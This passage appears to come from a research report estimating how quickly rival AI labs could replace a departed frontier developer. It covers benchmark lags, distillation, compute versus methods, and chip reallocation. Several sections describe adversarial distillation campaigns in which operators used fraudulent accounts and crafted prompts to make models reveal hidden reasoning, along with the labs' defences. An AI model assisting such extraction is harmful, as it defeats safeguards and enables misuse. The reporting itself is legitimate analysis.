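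DeepSeek's own results imply a much shorter lag. They put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The two sets of results differ mainly because they use different tests. On public mathematics and science questions, CAISI also found DeepSeek within a few points of the American models. But DeepSeek scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a private software test, and 46% against 79% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking unlikely. However, it weighted five subject areas equally, and DeepSeek did badly in the two that had only one test each in this evaluation.

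Epoch AI's scores support CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. V4 Pro scored just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8.5 months earlier. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored almost two points higher, at a level the frontier had passed only five months earlier. China's lag was therefore probably shorter than eight months.

Kimi K3 then set off a wider dispute over the size of the gap. American officials and company leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the gap could shrink to weeks (Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought this was far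 too generous to Moonshot. He put the gap at four months or more, with a best guess of six, partly because he expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice. The ECI figure of 4.4 months is just above his minimum.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested K3 only on cyberattacks. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In 41 exploit-writing tasks, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. An earlier British analysis, cited in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

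K3.1 Pro appeared to bring Moonshot closer still. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, above GPT-6 Astra's 53 and three points below Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, it was 11 to 12 points below the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). New American models explain at least part of the change. Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests between versions, which is why Raschka preferred the Progress Index, which showed a lag of 93 days.

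These data mostly support Amodei's judgement that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. His estimate that China is six to twelve months behind now looks high on general measures, but reasonable on private tests and in cybersecurity.

### What release dates and benchmarks hide

All these lags are between public releases, but a developer can use a model internally long before it sells access. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class.

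The lag between two developers' finished models is their public lag plus the time the leader waits before release, minus the time the follower waits, so equal waits leave the lag unchanged. Suppose a follower is 95 days behind in public and releases its model after 30 days of testing, while the leader waits 114 days. The follower is then 179 days behind in finished models, or almost six months. The frontier includes unreleased models, so the delay depends on this longer lag. The correction is probably small between American companies that test for similar periods, and larger for a follower that releases quickly.

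Even the release date can be ambiguous. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and everyone else on October 13. The model tied with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on September 1, so Google was either 29 or 42 days behind.

The ranking also depends on which skills a benchmark measures. In the scores Lee used in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall ECI but trailed it by three on the version limited to software engineering. At the general pace of progress, OpenAI was 1.7 months ahead overall and 2.6 months behind in software. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar profile in a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked first on their benchmark of valuable professional work but was weak at software engineering.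 Losing a company that leads in programming might therefore cause a longer delay in AI that automates software work than the overall index implies.

### Lags measured with the leader still present

Every lag here comes from a period when the leader was selling access to its models and showing others what was possible. The lags therefore don't measure how much of a follower's progress came from its own research and how much from what it learned from the leader. This is why the same six-month lag gave catch-up times from 4.4 to 12 months in Gan's model.

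Catch-up times between successive models have the same weakness. Cloutier and colleagues describe one company opening each era with promising research, and the others then working out what it did and reproducing it. The 4.8 months that open models needed to match Opus 4.5 were spent reproducing something that already worked. If the company that would have opened the next era withdraws, somebody else has to come up with the idea and make it work, which may take more or less time than copying it would have.

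The year after GPT-4's release is the closest example in the data of a leader that stopped improving. OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter, and its best score barely rose until spring 2024. Rivals still took almost 12 months to catch up, even though GPT-4 was on sale throughout. This is a single case from early in the industry's history, but the delay was far longer than the two-month gap that now separates the leading companies.

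The problem is less serious for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic than for their followers. These three companies have set every ECI record since GPT-4, so each has reached levels that no rival had yet shown to be possible. No Chinese or open-weight model has set a record in that time. A two-month gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore decent evidence of how soon OpenAI could replace Anthropic. Moonshot's three-month lag is much weaker evidence of how fast it would advance with nobody ahead of it.

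Autumn 2026 provided a partial test of whether Chinese progress depended on copying American models. American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese releases then attracted little attention for two months. The columnist She Zongming (2026) recounted in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that many observers took this as a sign of such dependence. K3.1 Pro ended the lull with a lag of 64 days on Raschka's measure, compared with 95 for K3 at its release, which counts against the strongest version of that view. But outsiders do not know how well the defences worked, and the American companies kept releasing models that Moonshot could study and try to match.

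## How followers copy the leader

A developer behind the frontier can learn a lot from the leader without repeating its research. It can pick up methods from papers, conversations and released products, and it benefits from knowing that something is possible. It can also distil the leader's models, which transfers some of their capabilities even if nobody outside knows how the leader built them. Copying helps keep lags short, but only while another developer is ahead.

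### Papers, talk and finished products

Publishing a paper gives its ideas to every developer on the same day. Google researchers described the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used the design to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after the paper. Releasing a model's weights gives away even more. After DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out why R1 was so effective. Here a richer American company was copying a Chinese one, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns against assuming that such exchanges mainly help the followers.

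A leading company that withdrew could shorten the delay by publishing its secret methods when it left, or lengthen it by withholding them.

Gossip among researchers can spread within days. A follower might hear that a rival's approach has worked and so learn where to look, but it usually won't get the code or the data this way. Researchers who change jobs bring much more with them.

Anyone who can use a product can also learn something about its design. For example, Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they are probably several times smaller than the full-sized versions. Clues like this give a follower an outline of the design, but the follower may need months of experiments to fill in the rest.

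Followers learn from the leader's product that something can be done, even if they have no clues about the method. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which a second runner broke within seven weeks of the first in 1954. Everyone learns this at once, and the leader can prevent it only by hiding the product. A follower can then move people and chips from several uncertain projects to one that another developer has already made work.

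Copying a method still takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that fully understood a new model on release day would need its own training run, which might take three months, while the leader moved further ahead. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to do research despite copying.

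### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model compute for longer before answering would give it new abilities. OpenAI said little about its method, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release itself showed that the approach worked at scale, and that competitors then redirected their efforts.

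DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a little over four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. For the o1 figure, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the additional training used relatively little compute.

Four months probably understates how long the whole catch-up took. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and open models took 8.5 months to match the preview on Cloutier and colleagues' wider set of benchmarks. DeepSeek also had a head start, since it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024. And it may have had more information than the announcement provided. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning, according to *How much does distillation really matter for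 Chinese LLMs?*, a post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

Anthropic's replication is more relevant to the withdrawal of a leading developer. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced o1's reasoning method within about two weeks of the model's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than five months after the o1 preview. If the rumour is right, a close rival can copy a major new idea in about two weeks and still need months to turn it into a competitive product.

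### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner case, because outsiders couldn't use it and had no outputs to copy. In November 2020, it won CASP14, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, other scientists then knew some high-level features of the design, such as its use of attention, the Transformer's central mechanism. They did not know the exact architecture, the error measures that training minimised or DeepMind's other training innovations.

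A small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 in about seven months with a program called RoseTTAFold. On the contest's proteins, its average TM-score, a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one, was about 80%, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read these numbers off a chart. The academics trained their program on 64 chips for four weeks, using roughly half as much compute as AlphaFold 2's training.

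RoseTTAFold scored ten points lower than AlphaFold 2 and fell short of a perfect score by twice as much. Nobody knows how long the academics behind RoseTTAFold would have needed to close the gap on their own. DeepMind published its full method on July 15, 2021, the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, so from then on they could read how AlphaFold 2 worked.

The four months and the seven months, like the catch-up times between successive models, measure how quickly followers can reproduce something that already works. If OpenAI or DeepMind had withdrawn a year earlier, the others would have had to find out for themselves that the goal was reachable.

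### How distillation works

The word "distillation" has two meanings, which RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* sets out. In the technical sense, a smaller "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. A rival can't do this through a paid interface, which doesn't expose enough of those probabilities. In everyday use, and throughout the disputes of 2026, distillation means training on the text that the teacher writes. It usually goes like this:

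1. The follower collects or writes a large set of prompts. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that this is now often the hardest part, especially if the prompts come with environments in which a model can practise later.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable part, so American developers usually hide it, and distillers look for ways to extract it.
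3. It filters out wrong, duplicate and garbled answers, sometimes with the teacher's help.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.
5. It improves the student with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

The last step is the hardest to copy. According to Interconnects, most of the computing in this step goes to generating the student's own attempts, and another model's attempts are no substitute. The teacher can still help by grading the student's attempts. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, says a distiller can also ask the teacher to explain its grading in full, then train on the explanation. Lambert doubts that grading by the strongest models adds much, because the grades are messy and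 the models are too expensive to use at that scale.

DeepSeek gave the clearest public demonstration of the first four steps, using its own model, R1, as the teacher. It had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them and used them to fine-tune existing open models, with no reinforcement learning on these students (TheSequence, *The Trace Is the Teacher*, 2026). The results below are for the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

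| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model keeps around nine-tenths of the teacher's score on AIME and GPQA. The smallest keeps most of the MATH score but little more than a third of the AIME score, so MATH scores alone would badly overstate how much it had learned.

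### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match these students' scores. It would need several times as much on GPQA and a hundred times as much or more on MATH. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference between two tests and thinks the saving from distillation across a broad range of abilities is closer to several-fold.

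The other evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on one-sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's mini models are another example. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some tests, particularly those that require recalling facts. Distilled models in general may look better on benchmarks than they are in use.

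Generating the teacher model's text takes little compute compared with what distillation saves. The 800,000 solutions from R1 came to about 4 billion tokens, while frontier models train on trillions. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

Distillation may also be getting less important. In Lambert's account, it gives a model a start in a new area, such as research-level physics, but most of the final performance comes from a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, the part of a model's performance that they can copy gets smaller. But *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that experiments disagree on whether distillation or reinforcement learning does more for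 reasoning when used alone.

### Anthropic's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they had a total of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers to politically sensitive questions |
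| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced the kind of training data that Anthropic tries to hide. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

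Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic's post includes no response from the companies. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, does quote some Chinese researchers, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". A former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread.

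Even if Anthropic is right about who did it, the volumes suggest that some companies benefited much more than others. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's share too small to have noticeably affected its next model. It estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and that MiniMax collected most of them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, so this is enough to make a real difference if the companies worked out how to use it. But researchers have often found that adding a particular teacher model's outputs to the training data unexpectedly makes the student model worse.

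CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't go to the trouble of distillation if it didn't benefit them. This is a persuasive reason to think distillation helps, but it may only save these companies money or a few weeks, and they might stay near the frontier without it.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Anthropic expanded its accusations in September to name seven developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that it attributed 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba operation alone, more than nine times the February total. In a joint cybersecurity advisory that month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of the strategy of six Chinese companies, "not merely a supplement". Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated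 distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain its AI models.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence of its effect on the models. Their list of teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 also includes several models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that came out long after the first R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the list may refer to later versions, but in that case those teachers can't explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1.

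The sharpest disagreement is over Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because Moonshot released K3 just over five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, which left too little time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, so somebody did collect such data. Moonshot could have added a late round of fine-tuning in five weeks, but given Lambert's timing argument, Fable 5 probably doesn't account for much of K3's performance. Older Claude and GPT models may still have contributed.

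### Defences against distillation

On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced distillers' data collection by 90 to 99%. The methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar problem. From early July, operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing their protected reasoning without breaking any encryption. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November, reports on its defences. In the company's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks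 to block model distillation*). OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning, so hiding the reasoning does reduce what a follower can learn.

These are large improvements, but a determined follower might not need much data. If Anthropic had cut the February volumes by 90%, Moonshot and MiniMax would still have collected 15 to 40 billion tokens, about as much as Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 to 4 billion, and the upper figure is as much as DeepSeek used to train student models on R1's outputs. Followers can also buy other people's conversations with the models, which Martindale says is harder to stop. CNAS adds that cloud companies that resell the models promise their customers privacy, so the developers may not see how those customers use them.

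### If the teacher stops

A follower can quickly copy what the leader has already done, but not what the leader would have done next, so the follower in Gan's model slows down as it catches up. If the leader stopped research but kept its last models available, the follower could still distill them, whereas after a shutdown it would have only the outputs it had saved.

A model can surpass the teacher it was distilled from. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and suggests that this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. But Anthropic also had its own data, methods and reinforcement learning to add. A follower would need these too to surpass its teacher, so it would have to do frontier research itself.

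The AI Futures Project applies this reasoning to whole countries. It argues that if American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. It adds that American companies are far from secure against state spies, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If American developers slowed down but improved their security, they could even end up further ahead of China. MTS Live's *America First* similarly suggests that slowing American models might be enough to slow progress worldwide, but says this is speculation. It calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

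Measuring how much distillation improves a Chinese model would be very hard. According to CNAS, it would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It would also require the original model and both sets of data, none of which outsiders have. Benchmark patterns don't settle the question, because a Chinese model that is strong in mathematics and coding might have gained those skills through distillation or because its developer chose to focus on them.

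Several people who follow Chinese developers closely think the dependence is modest. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that changes in access to distillation will not decide the balance between open and closed models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing this access for good would be a temporary setback. Independent companies would suffer most, while large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

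This is a good reply to the claim that Chinese developers could not advance without American models. It only partly answers the AI Futures Project, which also counts algorithms discovered in the US. Even a follower that never distilled anything would lose the example set by o1 and its successors.

If one American company withdrew, followers could still train on the outputs of the others' models. MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its campaign to a newer Claude model, and switching to GPT or Gemini would probably not take much longer. Lambert says that a smaller model is often a better teacher than the strongest ones, which the teams behind the leading open training recipes have struggled to use. Followers can also learn from open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the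 fine-tuning of its model Inkling. Followers would mainly miss whatever the departed company did best, such as Claude's work as an agent. Interconnects described that work as unmatched in February but predicted that others would equal it within months.

Distillation therefore matters a lot if all the leading American developers stop, but probably very little if only Anthropic or OpenAI withdraws. None of the leading American companies is known to rely on distilling its rivals' models, which the rivals' terms of service forbid. The remaining leaders would lose a source of ideas and of proof that an idea works.

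Nobody has measured how much followers gain from copying the leader, but the working formula shows why it could matter. Suppose 15% of OpenAI's pace came from things that Anthropic had made work first and that nobody else would have supplied. With a two-month lag and a target 24 months away, Anthropic's exit would then cause a delay of 6.6 months instead of two. If the remaining companies would have found half of those things at the same time, the delay would be 4.1 months.

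## Whether compute or ideas limits replacement

A rival that can no longer copy the leader has to find the next advance itself, which takes both chips and ideas. If chips are scarcer, the delay depends mainly on what happens to the leader's chips, since the rivals would know how to use them. If ideas are scarcer, the delay depends on the leader's unpublished methods and its researchers' judgement about what to try, and extra chips would help the rivals much less.

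If chips are the limit, models trained with more compute should be better almost regardless of who built them, and a company with plenty of chips should soon reach the frontier. If ideas are the limit, some companies should consistently build better models than others with the same compute, and a company could own more chips than it can use well.

### The case for compute

Over the decade before reasoning models, compute seems to have mattered more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that methods had improved remarkably fast but had still contributed less than the growth in compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached a similar conclusion from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and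 reasoning across many subjects:

log-odds of score = constant + b × log(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. The period effect represents methods that spread to everyone, and the developer effect represents a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce". The model effect is whatever remains. According to the fit, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2.

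Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier models' performance to training compute. They also broke down the rise in scores on the test from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer effects | +0.3 |
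| Model effects | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than all of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. If this pattern still held, a rival with enough chips could replace most of a departed leader's work without knowing its secrets.

Company secrets matter more across the whole range of models. Developer effects explain 14 to 18% of the overall variation in scores, and up to 34% in some groups of models from major developers. The coefficients imply that OpenAI gets about ten times as much from its compute as small developers do, and Anthropic about nine times. But both estimates are so uncertain that neither company may have any advantage, which makes the study least informative about the companies whose withdrawal would matter most.

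Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer, with those at the 90th percentile getting 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. Some of this gap probably reflects models specialised for other tasks. Some could also come from secret methods, because the equation assigns each company one fixed advantage for the whole period and counts anything the company invented during that time as a model effect. The 14 to 18% may therefore be too low.

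The frontier result has several weaknesses. It relies mainly on one benchmark, although a second, in mathematics, gave similar results. The compute figures for the largest proprietary models are outsiders' guesses. Scale still dominated when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these guesses, but this excluded most of the models at the actual frontier. Llama 2 70B is also a poor starting point, because GPT-4 was already on sale and much stronger. The 5,000-fold growth in compute measured from Llama 2 therefore overstates how fast compute grew at the frontier.

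### The case for methods

By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that the largest models, such as Claude Fable 5, used more.

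These figures are hard to reconcile with the regression. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10^27 operations. A model trained with 10^26 would need methods 40 times as efficient just to match it. Shared methods in their data improved about 3.5-fold a year, so a 40-fold gain would take three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimates a sixfold annual improvement, which would shorten that to two years. Yet the 2026 Claude models were far stronger than GPT-4.5 and came out less than two years after it. Either methods improved faster than both estimates suggest, or outsiders greatly overestimated GPT-4.5's compute. The second explanation is quite plausible, since Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

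Reasoning models account for part of the disagreement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but that differences in later training led them to score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the same index, 137 to o3's 149. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they added ten as a check, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

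Kaplan can see Anthropic's training records, so his evidence on its compute is better than any outsider's. But he doesn't say how much of the progress came from methods that only Anthropic has, which are all that the field would lose if it withdrew. Anthropic evidently thinks it has some such methods. When METR studied how fast the company's research was accelerating, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated reason, which was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

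Even valuable secrets may give a company a lead of only a few months. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, a company whose secrets halve the compute it needs is 4.6 months ahead of the others on methods. OpenAI has usually been within about three months of Anthropic, or ahead of it, without access to Anthropic's secrets. It presumably has secrets of its own that are about as useful.

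### Why new methods need chips

Part of the conflict disappears once we count *experiment compute*, the computing power used for research trials rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Mertens and colleagues measure only the compute that went into each finished model. If a company spends heavily on experiments and discovers a better method, they attribute the gain to the method and none of it to the chips that helped find it. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

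Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a simple account of how the two combine. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and the chips run the tests. Researchers without chips can't find out which of their ideas work, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress in methods is proportional to

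labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. Doubling the compute alone then raises the speed by 37%, and doubling both inputs doubles it.

Some methods are also hard to discover without very large experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. The design might make a training run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A developer that could do only the smaller run might dismiss the idea as useless.

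Over long periods, this effect looks very large. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, two advances that help more at larger scale account for 91% of the past decade's efficiency gains when those gains are extrapolated to a training run of 2 × 10^23 operations. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Growing compute made both advances more valuable, so dividing the credit between compute and ideas is somewhat arbitrary.

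Other advances don't depend on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several on small models and found that FlashAttention, a faster way to run the Transformer's central step, helps even with very little compute. A developer short of chips could still find improvements like this. Josephson explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that much of the debate about how fast AI could improve itself depends on which kind of advance matters more.

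Scale can't reconcile everything, though. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure the progress of their methods every few months. Training compute changes too little in that time to inflate the measured gains much. Leading developers are also only a few months apart, so if Anthropic's methods are better than OpenAI's today, a difference in scale probably isn't the reason.

The remaining conflict is over what a company with the chips but not the methods could have built. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that it could have matched most of the frontier's progress up to early 2025, whereas Kaplan's figures suggest that it would have fallen well short in 2026. Kaplan's evidence deserves more weight because it is more recent. But if new methods mostly come from experiments, the leader's chips still matter a lot, because rivals could use them to search for the same methods.

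### What rivals could do with the leader's chips

Suppose three equal companies each have a third of the chips. One withdraws and the other two split its chips, so each has 1.5 times as much compute as before. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, their pace rises by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22, and s in the working formula is −0.22. If the withdrawn company's chips stay idle, s is zero.

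The delays below are in months, for a target the leader would have reached in 24 months. They assume that the chips change hands on the day of the exit and that nothing else affects the rivals' speed.

| Share of the leader's chips that rivals get | Rise in pace | Runner-up 2 months behind | Runner-up 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| One third | 8% | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Two thirds | 15% | −1.5 | 2.0 |
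| All | 22% | −2.8 | 0.5 |

If the runner-up is close behind, giving rivals a third of the leader's chips is enough to cancel almost all of the delay. If rivals get all of the chips, the frontier reaches the target almost three months sooner than if the leader had stayed.

Gan assumes the square root in his models and did not measure it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, he applies it to the 18 months between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a lab cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 25%, it starts at 71% of its former pace. That would lengthen the 18 months to 25.5 if the lab's compute stayed fixed. But its stock of chips keeps growing, so it reaches each later stage with more of them than it would have had at full speed, and the period lengthens to only 22.1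 months.

If research compute instead rises by half, Gan's formula gives 15.8 months rather than 18. The 2.2 months saved would roughly cancel a two-month lag. Dividing 18 by 1.22 would have given a saving of 3.3 months.

Other estimates of how compute affects speed vary widely. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 gives a 20% rise in speed, close to the square root's 22%. A July 2026 analysis based on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates a much stronger effect. In that analysis, a company with a tenth of the research and development compute would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times, compared with 3.2 times under the square root. The estimate is higher because the cut reduces compute for final training runs and automated researchers as well as experiments, and a company needs training compute to turn a better method into a better model.

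If the same relation held for increases, 1.5 times as much compute would raise the pace by about 37%, and a close runner-up would bring the 24-month target forward by five months. This extrapolates from a huge cut in compute to a modest increase, so it is best treated as a sign that the square root could be too cautious.

But rivals might not use the chips for research. The leader's customers would need another supplier, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If the rivals divided the new chips between research and customers as they do their existing ones, their research compute would still rise by half. If they gave most of the chips to customers, the rise in pace would be much smaller. If the leader stopped research but kept serving customers, it might need most of its chips for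 them.

The chips a company holds when it leaves also lose importance quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. At that rate, a 50% increase equals about four and a half months of OpenAI's normal growth. Even if Anthropic left all its chips idle, its rivals could buy the new ones it would have ordered, so s would probably not stay at zero for long.

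### SpaceX's sale of computing capacity to Anthropic

In 2026, SpaceX sold a large amount of computing power to Anthropic, a rival AI developer. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had merged with xAI in February. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, recounts that Anthropic was so short of capacity that it tightened its subscribers' usage limits at busy times of day. SpaceX had computing power to spare and also made a deal with Google.

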